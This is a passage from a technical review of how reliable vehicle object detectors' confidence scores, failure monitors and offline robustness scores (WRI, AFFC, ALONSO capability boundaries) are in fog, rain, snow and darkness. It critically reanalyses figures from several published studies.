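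The precision figures in the same paper suggest that the answer may depend on the class. For pedestrians, YOLO11m's precision was 75% in clear weather and 74% at night, although it found far fewer of them at night. The pedestrian boxes it did produce at night were thus about as reliable as those in clear weather, and their scores may well be too. For cars, precision fell from 85% to 69%. Unless the scores of the car boxes fell by a similar amount, YOLO11m was overconfident about cars at night. A single ECE over all classes and boxes cannot show whether the scores stayed reliable for pedestrians or became too high for cars.

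DETR's ECE is too large to be explained by a low score floor. Mahin and colleagues do not say whether its scores were too high or too low, but their precision, recall and object counts imply that about 40% of its boxes were correct in clear weather and about 19% at night. Underconfidence means that more boxes are correct than the scores imply, so it can never contribute more to the ECE than the share of boxes that are correct. At night, it can therefore account for at most 0.19 of the total ECE of 0.58, so at least two-thirds of the error must be overconfidence.

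DETR's average score equals its precision plus its ECE if both figures cover the same boxes and its scores were too high throughout the range. The paper does not confirm the first assumption. If both hold, the average score would have been about 0.83 in clear weather and 0.77 at night, a drop of only 0.06 while the share of correct boxes halved, much as in Khandal and Vidyarthi's experiment. For Faster R-CNN, the same reasoning shows only that some of the error at night was overconfidence.

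### How much of the change is due to weather?

Mahin and colleagues took their clear images from one dataset and their bad-weather images from another, ACDC, so the two sets differ in cameras, roads and labels as well as weather. The fog results suggest that these other differences may explain much of the apparent effect of weather on DETR's calibration. Four of the five detectors lost almost no mAP50 in fog, and DETR lost only 3%. Yet DETR's calibration error rose by 0.09 between the clear images and the fog images, about twice the difference between its lowest and highest calibration errors within ACDC.

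A fairer test would use images of the same places in normal conditions. ACDC already includes such images, but researchers would still need labels for them.

DETR also seems to have been a weak detector in this study. Its mAP50 in clear weather was 0.28, compared with 0.68 for YOLO11m, even though all five detectors had the same number of training rounds and learning rate. The result for DETR is therefore not good evidence about transformer-based detectors in general.

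Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two three-dimensional detectors, one using cameras and one using a laser scanner, on ten simulated corruptions of the sensor data at three strengths. Before any correction of the scores, the corruptions raised detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), on a scale of 0 to 100, from 8.6 to 13.0 for the camera detector and from 15.5 to 22.5 for the laser detector. Because the scenes stayed the same and only the sensor data changed, the corruptions must have caused the increase.

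These figures also exclude boxes with near-zero confidence. Beemelmanns and colleagues calculated the error at acceptance thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60 and averaged the results. They stopped at 0.60 because higher thresholds might have left no boxes for rare classes. With the lowest-scoring boxes excluded, calibration clearly got worse under corruption. This is another reason to doubt that the stable ECE of the YOLO models reflects the boxes a vehicle would use, although the comparison is loose because the detectors and the task differ. The averages also pool all the corruptions, so they do not isolate fog, rain or snow, and none of the corruptions was real weather.

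A change of place can also affect calibration, even without any corruption. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. Its uncorrected D-ECE there was 10.1, somewhat higher than the 8.6 for the detector trained on scenes from both cities. The smaller training set may explain part of the difference, but a vehicle maker should not assume that every loss of calibration on a foggy road comes from the fog.

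### Too confident, or not confident enough?

Discounting confidence scores makes sense only if they are too high, so the direction of the error matters more here than its size. The evidence of overconfidence in poor conditions is fairly consistent for detectors that were already overconfident in good ones. A reliability diagram from Beemelmanns and colleagues shows that the uncorrected laser detector's scores are too high on clean data. Corrupting the data increased its calibration error by almost half, most likely because it became more overconfident, though the paper does not report the direction of the error under corruption. DETR's scores on real night images also appear to be much too high.

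A detector can be wrong even when its confidence is close to 1. In *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) show a night scene from ACDC in which Faster R-CNN labels a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999, although the box fits the train closely (IoU 0.917). No plausible discount to the score would catch this error, because even multiplying it by 0.6 leaves about 0.60, far above the usual acceptance threshold.

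The example shows that a high score at night cannot by itself rule out an error, but it does not show how common such errors are. Even a perfectly calibrated detector would be wrong on about one in every thousand boxes that it scored 0.999, and a vehicle that processes many frames per second would soon encounter such an error. The mistake in the example is also not necessarily dangerous, since a vehicle has to stop for both trains and buses. To learn whether darkness makes confident errors more frequent, researchers would have to count them among all the boxes with scores that high, by day and by night.

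In the clearest measurement from real fog, by contrast, the probabilities were too low. Taylor and colleagues calculated corrected probabilities, rather than using raw scores, and these were almost perfectly calibrated on BDD100K. In the 256 fog images from DAWN, 17% of the boxes given a probability near 9.1% were real, so boxes with similar detector outputs were nearly twice as likely to be real as on BDD100K. As with ACDC, the dataset changed along with the weather, so fog may not be the only cause.

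Fading objects could produce this kind of underconfidence. For example, a detector might give 1,000 boxes a probability near 9% in clear weather, and 90 of them might be real. In fog, 100 real cars that would normally score much higher might leave so little evidence in the image that they join this group. Then 190 of the 1,100 boxes would be real, or 17%, although their scores would still be near 9%.

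High scores can also become unreliable at night, when headlights and reflections on a wet road may produce patterns that a detector trained in daylight mistakes for cars. Consistent with this, Faster R-CNN's precision for cars fell from 48% in clear weather to 18% on the night images. If many of the new false alarms received high scores, the detector would be overconfident at high scores while still being underconfident at low ones. This remains a hypothesis, because no study described here has checked both high and low scores for one detector in real bad weather.

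*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detectors that operate in conditions unlike those of their training, notes that such detectors may be overconfident or underconfident, and that the direction can vary with the class, the size of the object and the region of the image. It also explains that this problem is more complicated in detection than in classification because a detector first picks out candidate regions, explicitly or implicitly, and then scores them. New conditions change both which regions are scored and the scores they receive, so there is no general reason for confidence to err in one direction.

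Multiplying every score by the same factor would work badly when high scores are too high and low scores are too low. Suppose that in fog, 60% of the boxes scored 0.90 are correct, as are 17% of the boxes scored 0.09. Multiplying every score by 0.6 gives 0.54 and 0.054. This reduces the error for the high-scoring boxes from 0.30 to 0.06, but increases it for the low-scoring boxes, including those around faded cars, from 0.08 to almost 0.12.

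## Can confidence warn of objects the detector has missed?

A discount changes only the scores of boxes that the detector has output. Many missed objects have a box whose score is too low for acceptance, and confidence can warn of those, but not of objects with no box. Researchers have tried other signals, and several outperform plain confidence. But most of their experiments test whether a signal can identify poor images or low average accuracy, not whether it can reveal a missed object such as a pedestrian.

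### What calibrated scores can and cannot count

Suppose a detector's scores stay perfectly calibrated even in fog. A box with a score of 0.7 then adds 0.7 to the expected number of real objects and 0.3 to the expected number of false alarms. Summing over the boxes in a frame gives two estimates that need no labels:

expected false alarms = Σ(1 − s) over accepted boxes,

expected objects lost to the threshold = Σs over rejected boxes,

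where s is the score. The decision rule of Taylor and colleagues calculates the first sum for every frame, using its corrected probabilities. In the street scene, with the acceptance threshold at 0.25, the sums are 1.68 false alarms and 0.30 lost objects. The true number is one of each, though a single frame is far too little to test the estimates.

If there is also a second cyclist, far ahead in the fog, for whom the detector outputs no box, both sums and the calibration of the six boxes stay the same, but recall falls from 3/4 to 3/5. To calculate recall, the vehicle would need a count of all the objects on the road, including those without a box.

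Taylor and colleagues report that 11–18% of objects are never detected, even with the score floor at 0.001, so no acceptance threshold can recover them. The detector may still have found some of these objects. Its box may overlap the object too little to count as a match, or the routine that deletes duplicate boxes may have removed a correct box on a person standing close to another. Taylor and colleagues do not split the range by weather, so readers cannot tell from it how much fog or darkness adds.

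As weather worsens, the estimate of lost objects can still fall while the vehicle misses more of them. In thickening fog, a distant car's score may first drop below the acceptance threshold, where the second sum still counts it. Later the detector may produce no matching box, and the car drops out of the sum. Precision is no better a guide, because it can hold steady while the detector finds far fewer objects, as YOLO11m's did for pedestrians at night.

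An older result shows that a detector can miss far more objects than it falsely reports. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, trained detectors on the driving dataset nuImages and tested them on BDD45K, a set of 45,000 images from BDD100K. According to the breakdown that Taylor and colleagues cite, a Faster R-CNN variant missed 58.1% of the objects, while only 13.2% of its accepted boxes were wrong. For every 1,000 objects, it found 419, missed 581 and produced about 64 false alarms, or about nine misses for each false alarm. Despite these misses, the accepted boxes could have been perfectly calibrated, with an average score of 0.87.

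Badly placed boxes don't explain most of these misses, because the IoU cut-off was only 0.1. The misses don't measure the effect of weather either, because BDD45K mixes all conditions and the acceptance thresholds came from nuImages. Lower thresholds would have recovered some of the objects.

### Predicting failure from the detector's internal features

A detector's backbone, the part that analyses the image, produces a stack of numerical maps called features before the detector draws any boxes. These features exist even when the detector finds nothing. In *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) trained a second network to predict from these features whether the detector is failing.

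They first ran the detector, a Faster R-CNN for people and cars, on labelled images it had not trained on. They calculated mAP for each frame and marked the frames below a cut-off as failures. A miss lowers a frame's mAP, so this definition of failure covers misses as well as false alarms and badly placed boxes. The second network takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each feature map in the backbone's last layer and outputs a probability of failure.

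Researchers usually evaluate such a signal by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad image gets a stronger warning than a randomly chosen good one. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the good image gets the stronger warning more often than the bad one. Two AUROC values are comparable only if both experiments define "bad" in the same way.

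Rahman and colleagues compared their network with a plain alarm that triggers when the average confidence of boxes scoring above 0.5 is low. They used BDD100K and KITTI, another driving dataset, and two sizes of backbone:

| Training data | Test data | Backbone | AUROC, average confidence | AUROC, internal features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet18 | 0.320 | 0.902 |
| KITTI | KITTI | ResNet50 | 0.358 | 0.846 |
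| BDD100K | BDD100K | ResNet18 | 0.653 | 0.820 |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | ResNet50 | 0.665 | 0.795 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | ResNet18 | 0.507 | 0.696 |
| BDD100K | KITTI | ResNet50 | 0.566 | 0.587 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | ResNet18 | 0.623 | 0.856 |
| KITTI | BDD100K | ResNet50 | 0.710 | 0.825 |

The internal features score higher in every row, though one margin is only 0.02. Surprisingly, average confidence scored well below 0.5 when both training and test images came from KITTI, because failing frames there tended to have higher average confidence than successful ones. This could be the selection effect again, since the average rises when the weakest boxes drop out. On BDD100K, lower average confidence did indicate failure, but only weakly. A vehicle maker could not rely on average confidence as an alarm, because its relationship to failure reversed between datasets.

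Rahman and colleagues also tested a much simpler signal, the number of boxes scoring above 0.5, because they suspected that crowded frames might be harder. On KITTI its AUROC was 0.128 and 0.110 for the two backbones. If a high count was the warning, as their reasoning implies, then warning on a low count instead would give 0.872 and 0.890, roughly equal to the trained network. The reversed signal does poorly elsewhere, reaching only about 0.63 on BDD100K. A low count may indicate missed objects, but it may also just pick out frames with few objects, where a single error greatly lowers the frame's mAP.

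It is also unclear how much the network learns about the detector itself. Rahman and colleagues tried features from a separate network that was trained to recognise kinds of places and had no access to the detector. When they trained on KITTI and tested on BDD100K, these features scored 0.837 with the smaller detector, almost as high as the 0.856 for the detector's own features. With the larger detector, they scored only 0.637, compared with 0.825 for the detector's own. Some of the network's performance may therefore come from recognising difficult scenes.

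The alarm caught 52–66% of failing frames when the training and test images came from the same dataset, and 79–82% when they did not. These rates don't account for false warnings, so the alarm did not necessarily work better in the second case. None of the tests separated failures caused by bad weather from those with other causes.

Detector performance on a single frame is noisy, so monitoring it frame by frame can raise unnecessary alarms. A later paper, *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020), therefore predicts mAP over a sliding window of images. The window makes the warning steadier but delays it. At ten frames per second, a ten-frame window covers one second, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 20 metres.

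Taylor and colleagues ran into the same noise when they tried to choose a separate acceptance threshold for each image. They tried predicting the threshold from the pixels, the pattern of confidence scores and the detector's image features, and all three methods failed criteria set in advance. Picking each image's best threshold in hindsight appeared much better than using a fixed one, but they attribute 87–91% of that advantage on BDD100K to chance. This suggests that much of the difference between good and bad frames is luck, which no signal can predict. It doesn't refute the results on failing frames, since choosing a threshold is a different task.

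### A degraded image is not the same as a failing detector

Oksuz and colleagues wanted a detector to reject whole images it could not handle. They calculate an image's uncertainty as 1 minus the average of its three highest box confidence scores, so the signal is still based on confidence. If the uncertainty exceeds a limit, the system flags the scene for a human.

The signal reached an AUROC of about 0.97 and 0.98 for the two driving detectors tested. Averaging over all the boxes gave lower values, 0.84 and 0.92, probably because most boxes are low-scoring noise. But the "bad" images in this test, which included photographs of wildlife and house numbers, contained none of the detectors' object classes. The AUROC therefore measures how well the signal flags images that contain no road users, not how well it flags images in which the detector has missed one.

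The three highest scores in the street scene are 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38, which gives an uncertainty of 0.33. If the detector had also missed ten pedestrians entirely in the same scene, the uncertainty would still be 0.33. An empty road in perfect weather would produce only low scores and so look like an image to reject.

The signal is somewhat related to performance. Oksuz and colleagues also tested artificially corrupted images, and the average precision of a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday objects fell as image uncertainty rose. Heavy corruption lowers even the highest scores, so the signal can indicate a general loss of vision, but it may not change when the detector misses only a few distant objects.

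Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, built a signal that does not depend on boxes. They attached a small network to the internal layers of a standard detector and trained it on deliberately degraded photographs. The training pulls the network's outputs together for different photographs with the same combination of blur, noise or compression, and pushes them apart when the combinations differ. The output then reflects the kind and strength of the degradation more than the content of the picture. The warning score is

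1 − z · μ,

where z is the output for the current image and μ is a running average of the outputs for clean images. It is close to 0 for a clean image and grows as the image departs from clean conditions. The operator sets the alarm level from clean images, according to how many false alarms are tolerable, and may have to reset it for a new camera.

Becker and colleagues compared this score with detector confidence, using the same average of the three best boxes as Oksuz and colleagues. Both signals had to tell clean COCO images from corrupted ones at five strengths. The table gives the AUROC for their best-performing detector (YOLOv10-m) and for the best confidence signal at full strength:

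| Signal | 1 (mildest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Degradation score | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The degradation score is clearly better at recognising corrupted images. This test doesn't show whether it is better at recognising failure, because it counts every corrupted image as bad even if the detector finds everything in it. If mild blur does little harm to detection, confidence should barely react to it, but the test penalises confidence for this. Becker and colleagues say that their score is not a calibrated predictor of task failure. Some degraded images remain easy for the detector, and it can also fail on clean ones.

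A monitor that recognises degraded images perfectly can still be a much weaker predictor of detector failure. In a hypothetical drive of 1,000 frames, 500 are foggy, and the detector fails on 150 of the foggy frames and 25 of the clear ones. A monitor that recognises fog perfectly has an AUROC of 1 for detecting degraded images but only 0.72 for predicting failure, because 350 of its 500 alarms are on frames where the detector is working, and it misses the 25 failures in clear air. Real fog can be even less informative, because it barely affected most of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested.

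Real weather was also harder to recognise than artificial corruption. Becker and colleagues tested on three driving datasets, keeping only conditions with strong visible effects, such as dense fog and heavy snow. The AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.91, and from 0.72 to 0.97 after they added artificial weather to the training. They did not publish a comparison with confidence on these images, so the evidence for the advantage in the table comes only from artificial corruption.

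Unlike any confidence signal, the degradation score can rise even when the detector outputs no boxes. This may happen in thick fog, where the detector's output looks the same as it would on an empty road. The score is therefore useful as a warning about conditions, much like recognising the weather directly, but it cannot show whether the detector has missed an object.

### Estimating accuracy over many images

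Other researchers try to estimate a detector's mAP on unlabelled images, using methods that follow the same basic steps. They alter the images in labelled datasets in many ways and measure both their chosen signal and the true mAP on each altered set. They then fit a straight line, mAP ≈ w₀ + w₁ × signal, and use it to estimate mAP on a new dataset.

In *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) test how much a detector's boxes move when some of its internal features are randomly set to zero, a technique called dropout. They run the detector on each image without and then with dropout, pair up the boxes from the two runs, and measure how well each pair overlaps. Boxes that hardly move suggest an accurate detector.

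The method in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) needs only one run of the detector. A detector usually generates many overlapping candidate boxes for an object and keeps the one with the highest score. Yoo and colleagues compare the candidates with the boxes the detector keeps. A high-confidence final box surrounded by other confident candidates suggests a correct detection. A low-confidence box whose candidates all cluster in the same place suggests that the detector is repeatedly proposing boxes where there is no object. Yoo and colleagues fit a line to both measurements together.

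The table gives the average error of each estimate, in mAP points. Yang and colleagues' figures are for one detector, and Yoo and colleagues' are averages over four detectors and two ways of altering the images.

| Signal | Yang: vehicles | Yang: pedestrians | Yoo: vehicles | Yoo: pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 7.60 | 4.13 | 9.27 | 6.03 |
| Box stability | 2.25 | 3.29 | 6.94 | 6.22 |
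| Candidate boxes | – | – | 4.61 | 3.57 |

Both new signals beat average confidence for vehicles, but box stability has little or no advantage for pedestrians. Confidence can also be badly wrong on one dataset while working tolerably on others. In Yang and colleagues' vehicle test, the mAP estimate based on confidence was off by 31 points on the traffic dataset DETRAC, where the true mAP was 41. Yang and colleagues also tried measuring how much dropout changed the scores instead of the box positions. This worked less well, probably because overconfident scores barely change even when the boxes move.

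We can learn little about bad weather from these errors, however, because Yoo and colleagues altered only the images used to fit the line and tested on ordinary ones. For one detector, the error of box stability was 3.1 points when they fitted the line to images with changes such as brightness and rotation, and 13.5 points when they fitted it to images with noise, blur, snow or fog. The relation between stability and accuracy evidently depends on how the image has been altered, so a line fitted to artificial fog may not hold in real fog.

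Yoo and colleagues also ran a harder test on only the tenth of the images where the detector did worst. The error of their vehicle estimate rose from 5.7 to 13.1 points. An overestimate of that size could make a detector that finds almost nothing look usable. Fitting a separate line to very low mAP values reduced the error to 5.6 points, but using that line in a vehicle would first require a way to recognize that the detector was doing that badly.

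Box stability has a more basic weakness as a warning of missed objects. Yang and colleagues note that when mAP is extremely low, too many objects go undetected, and without boxes there is nothing to compare. Their formula also averages over the smaller of the two sets of boxes. If dropout removes the pedestrian's box and leaves the other three in place, the score covers only those three and stays high. A box that disappears under a slight disturbance seems like a good warning of a coming miss, but the score doesn't count it.

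Both methods assess a detector over a set of images, not at a single moment on the road. Yang and colleagues found only a weak link between stability and accuracy on single images, and needed more than 50 images for a low error. Yoo and colleagues' results settled at about 150 images. At ten frames per second, collecting that many images takes 5 to 15 seconds, and a vehicle would probably need longer because consecutive frames are nearly identical. A fleet operator could use these estimates to find regions or seasons in which a detector performs poorly, but they are too slow to warn a vehicle about a pedestrian in front of it.

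### Evidence from outside the current frame

A vehicle can also use what happened on earlier drives. Gurău, Tong and Posner (2016) used observations gathered over time to model how well a robot's perception works at each place. They tested the model on 60 kilometres of urban driving, where the robot had to choose when and where to drive autonomously. Including the scene's visual appearance made the predictions more accurate. *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) continued this work with probabilistic predictions meant to help a vehicle avoid failures.

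A record of a place can include missed objects, unlike a confidence score, if someone has compared the earlier detections with the objects that were really there. It might show that the detector often overlooks pedestrians at one badly lit crossing. But it can only be used to predict a rate for the place, not to tell whether a pedestrian is there now. It also depends on earlier visits in similar conditions, and Li and colleagues note that a vehicle may rarely have encountered a given combination of weather and light on the same stretch of road.

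The remaining option is to look for contradictions. If the detector reports a cyclist in five consecutive frames, none in the sixth and the cyclist again in the seventh, it probably missed a real object in the sixth. Unlike the image-level signals, this check can identify a specific missed object. But it works only if the detector finds the object at some point, so it can't reveal a pedestrian whom fog hides in every frame.

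A second sensor can help reveal objects the camera has missed. Suppose there are 100 objects, of which the camera misses 30 and a laser scanner misses 20. If the two sensors fail independently, both miss about 6 of the same objects, so comparing their outputs exposes 24 of the camera's 30 misses. If the laser's 20 misses are all among the camera's 30, the comparison exposes only 10. Fog makes such overlap more likely because it weakens the laser's returns from the same distant objects that it hides from the camera.

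## What do offline robustness scores measure?

Offline robustness scores measure how much of its detection performance an object detector keeps in bad conditions. Researchers calculate them from tests on labelled images, where they can count the objects the detector misses. A vehicle cannot do this while driving, so its maker can run the tests beforehand. Khandal and Vidyarthi hoped to build a run-time signal from scores of this kind.

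| Score | What it measures | Weather in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mean corruption mAP (Khandal and Vidyarthi) | mAP over three strengths of fog, glare and snow | Artificial |
| Weather Robustness Index (Mahin and colleagues) | Share of clear-weather mAP50 that remains in bad weather | Real |
| Average first failure coefficient (Pettersen and Zhu) | Strength at which the detector's main result first changes | Artificial |
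| Capability boundary (Li and colleagues) | Combinations of conditions in which a detector meets a fixed requirement | Artificial |

Each score averages over differences that matter on the road, and three of the four depend on how well artificial weather represents real weather.

### Mean corruption mAP

The idea of an offline robustness score comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 artificial corruptions, including fog, snow, blur and noise, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths each. For each corruption, they added up a classifier's error rates over the five strengths and divided by the same sum for an older network, AlexNet. The average over all 15 is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and the later ResNet-50 scored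 76.7. But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%). When they counted only the errors that the corruptions added, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) adapted the test to detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*. They average a detector's AP over all corruptions and strengths, then divide by its AP on clean images to get the share it keeps. Faster R-CNN kept 60% on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and only 33% on Cityscapes. PASCAL VOC consists of fairly simple photographs, while the street scenes in Cityscapes contain many small objects. The PASCAL figure uses a more lenient IoU cut-off, but the spread still suggests that the score depends as much on the test images as on the detector's design.

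Khandal and Vidyarthi simplified this further. For each corruption c they sum mAP over three strengths, and then they average over the three corruptions:

CmAP꜀ = mAP(low) + mAP(medium) + mAP(high),

MCmAP = (CmAP for fog + CmAP for glare + CmAP for snow) / 3.

Their YOLOv3 detector, trained on KITTI, gave these values:

| Corruption | Low | Medium | High | Published sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.793 | 0.391 | 0.165 | 1.349 |
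| Glare | 0.712 | 0.524 | 0.291 | 1.528 |
| Snow | 0.890 | 0.890 | 0.595 | 2.373 |

The resulting MCmAP is 1.75. The formula adds the mAP at three corruption strengths, so the maximum is 3 and 1.75 corresponds to an average mAP of about 0.58. The paper gives no mAP for unaltered images, so readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall the corruptions caused. The detector would be very robust if its clean mAP were 0.60, but would have lost more than a third of its mAP if it had started at 0.95.

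A detector that found nothing in fog would also score 1.75 if its sums were 3.0 for snow and 2.25 for glare. Averaging over classes hides similarly large differences. Between low and high fog, AP fell from 0.86 to 0.41 for pedestrians and from 0.78 to 0.05 for trucks.

The inputs may also be unreliable. The results for low and medium snow are identical to three decimals in all eight classes, so the two settings probably produced the same images. The detector trained on all 7,481 images in KITTI's labelled training set, and the paper names no separate test set. If the test images were corrupted copies of the training images, the results are inflated, and the AP of 1.0 for cars in medium snow would be consistent with that. I would treat 1.75 as an illustration of the formula, not a measurement of YOLOv3.

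### The Weather Robustness Index and percentage drop

Mahin and colleagues compare performance in real bad weather with performance in clear weather. They calculate a drop for each condition and one index for all of them:

Drop = max(0, (mAP_clear − mAP_weather) / mAP_clear) × 100%,

WRI = average mAP over fog, rain, snow and night / mAP_clear.

A WRI of 1 means that the detector lost nothing on average.

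| Detector | Clear mAP50 | Average in bad weather | WRI | Drop at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.602 | 0.437 | 0.73 | 57.5% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.670 | 0.501 | 0.75 | 52.8% |
| YOLO11m | 0.682 | 0.509 | 0.75 | 53.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.559 | 0.450 | 0.80 | 50.4% |
| DETR | 0.280 | 0.192 | 0.69 | 62.9% |

Faster R-CNN has the highest WRI of the five detectors, but YOLO11m has a higher mAP50 in fog, rain and snow and at night. Faster R-CNN retains a larger share of its clear-weather mAP50 only because that score is lower to begin with. Michaelis and colleagues found a starker case when they trained a detector solely on COCO images repainted in the style of random artworks. The share of AP that survived corruption rose from 50% to 66%, but AP under corruption fell from 18.2 to 14.1. If two detectors score the same in bad weather, the one that scores worse in clear weather gets the higher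 ratio, so WRI alone is not enough to choose a detector.

The index also gives the four conditions equal weight, regardless of how often a vehicle encounters them. YOLO11m's score of 0.75 is close to its result in rain and snow, where it kept 76% of its clear-weather mAP50, but it kept 100% in fog and only 46% at night.

The loss in AP varies even more between classes than between conditions. At night, YOLO11m lost 22% of its AP for cars, 35% for pedestrians, 78% for buses and 91% for trucks. Since mAP weights classes equally, the 22 trucks in the night images count as much as the 2,000 cars. Weighting each class by its number of objects in those images would change YOLO11m's average night drop from 54% to about 26%. Both are valid averages, but both are far below the loss for trucks.

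The clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, which distorts the drops as well as complicating the calibration results. Faster R-CNN's AP for trucks was 0.48 on the clear images and 0.61 in fog. Fog does not make trucks easier to see, and with 401 trucks in the fog images, luck is an unlikely explanation. Those trucks were probably easier to detect for other reasons, such as being closer. The drop formula turns this gain into a zero, which hides the evidence that the datasets may differ in difficulty. If the bad-weather dataset is easier in general, the published drops for rain, snow and night understate the effect of the weather.

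### The average first failure coefficient

Pettersen and Zhu turn the question round. They don't measure how well a detector performs at a fixed strength of fog, but how strong the fog must be before the detector's output changes. For each image, the search raises the effect in steps of 2.5% and stops when the class of the best-recognised object changes or its box no longer overlaps enough with the original one. The strength at that point is the image's first failure coefficient, and the average over all images is the AFFC. A detector whose result never changes scores 1. The table gives the average over 100 images, with the standard deviation between images in brackets:

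| Effect | Detectron2 | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv11s | YOLOv5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.54 (0.25) | 0.70 (0.18) | 0.61 (0.28) | 0.59 (0.26) |
| Rain | 0.40 (0.21) | 0.62 (0.20) | 0.40 (0.24) | 0.39 (0.26) |
| Snow | 0.13 (0.20) | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0.19 (0.23) |

Pettersen and Zhu read these numbers as operating limits. They write that Faster R-CNN's score of 0.70 implies that one can expect it to fail in fog above 70%. But 0.70 is an average, so the detector fails on many images well below 70%. If the failure points are roughly normally distributed, it fails on half of the images before fog reaches 70%, and a limit at which it still works on 95% of images would be about 40%. For YOLOv11s, the same calculation lowers the limit from 61% to about 16%. The paper suggests combining the average with the standard deviation, and a safety limit clearly needs both.

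The AFFC measures stability, which is only part of reliability, because it scores a detector against its own output on the original image, not against the true objects. A detector that labels a pedestrian as a cyclist in clear air and keeps doing so in thick fog gets a perfect score.

Following only the best-recognised object makes the score overstate robustness even more, because that object is usually large and close, and fog hides large, close objects last.

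The search also stops at the first change, which is a fair summary only if the detector keeps failing at every higher strength. Pettersen and Zhu call this property monotonicity and say it is unclear whether detectors have it. If they don't, the AFFC depends on how many strengths are tested. Suppose that fog has no lasting effect, but at each step there is a 2% chance that the result changes temporarily. With steps of 2.5%, a third of the images would be counted as failures before the fog reached 50% strength. With steps of 1%, which Pettersen and Zhu propose for greater accuracy, almost two-thirds would be.

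A second experiment, on detectors that find the cones marking a racing track, shows that a detector with a better average over effects can still be less stable under one of them. Extra training on artificial bad weather, together with more images of orange cones, raised the average AFFC over seven effects from 83.9% to 89.6%. Most of the improvement came from glare and brightness. In snow, all the retrained versions were less stable than the original detector, scoring at most 69.7% compared with its 72.4%.

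### Capability boundaries over combinations of weather

A failure point for fog and another for rain do not determine what happens in a foggy drizzle at dusk. Li and colleagues therefore test combinations. Their framework, ALONSO, edits KITTI images to add fog, low light, rain, falling snow or snow on the ground, each at nine levels from 0 to 1. For every combination it measures the detector's F1, which balances false alarms against misses:

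F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + false alarms + misses),

where TP is the number of correct boxes. A combination passes if F1 is at least 0.65. The line between passing and failing combinations is the detector's capability boundary.

Unlike mAP, F1 measures performance at a specific acceptance threshold, here 0.25, so it is closer to how a detector would perform in a vehicle. The required F1 of 0.65 has no safety rationale. Li and colleagues chose it because it was the highest multiple of 0.05 that all three of their detectors reached in clear conditions. A detector with 90% precision could pass while missing almost half of the vehicles. The test also ignores pedestrians, cyclists, and vehicles less than 25 pixels tall.

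That last exclusion removes many of the distant vehicles that fog hides first, and none of the four scores is broken down by distance. Suppose a detector finds all 10 near cars and 8 of 10 distant ones in clear air, but all 10 near cars and only 1 distant one in fog. Its overall recall falls by 39%, while its recall is unchanged for near cars and falls by about 88% for distant ones.

Combinations of conditions can reverse the ranking of detectors. In clear conditions, YOLO11s had the highest F1, at 0.782, compared with 0.734 for Faster R-CNN and 0.699 for RT-DETR-L, a transformer-based detector. With fog at 0.5 and low light at its maximum, YOLO11s scored 0.643 and was the only one of the three to fail. The margins were small, as the other two scored 0.663 and 0.667. YOLO11s still passed most often overall, in 3,007 of the 4,201 distinct settings, compared with 2,266 and 489 for the other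 two.

Three effects at nine levels give 729 combinations, and each test means running the detector on thousands of images. ALONSO saves most of this work by fitting a Gaussian process, a statistical model that draws a smooth surface through the measured F1 values and attaches an uncertainty to every untested setting. If the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s, the probability that a setting passes is

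p = Φ((μ − 0.65) / s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After seven tests of YOLO11s with fog and low light, for example, the prediction for one setting was 0.658 with a standard deviation of 0.078, so p was 0.54, little better than a coin toss. ALONSO picks the test that it expects to reduce the sum of p(1 − p) over all untested settings the most. It chose this one, and the measured F1 was 0.643, a fail.

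Testing stops once few settings remain uncertain. For three effects, this took 69 tests on average instead of 729. In 188 of 190 trials, the boundary misclassified at most 5% of the failing settings and at most 5% of the passing ones. In the other two trials, Faster R-CNN failed at only 6 and 13 settings, and the boundary misclassified one of them as passing each time. Rare failures are the hardest to find by sampling, which is a problem for a safety test.

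A boundary learned for one detector predicts another detector's failures poorly. Li and colleagues checked settings between the grid points, and about half of these settings were failures. A detector's own boundary misclassified 0.95% of them, while another detector's boundary misclassified 34.5%. Shifting the borrowed boundary up or down to fit the new detector, using the same number of tests, still left 12.3% wrong. So the detectors differ by more than a constant amount, because they respond differently to fog relative to darkness. A maker that replaces or retrains its detector should expect to repeat the tests.

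Boundaries also vary from scene to scene. To predict the boundary for a new image, ALONSO uses the clear version of that image and the measured boundaries of similar-looking images from the same drive. Its predictions were right for 78% of weather settings, and for 82% after four tests on the new image. Even with those tests, it predicted that 16% of the failing settings would pass.

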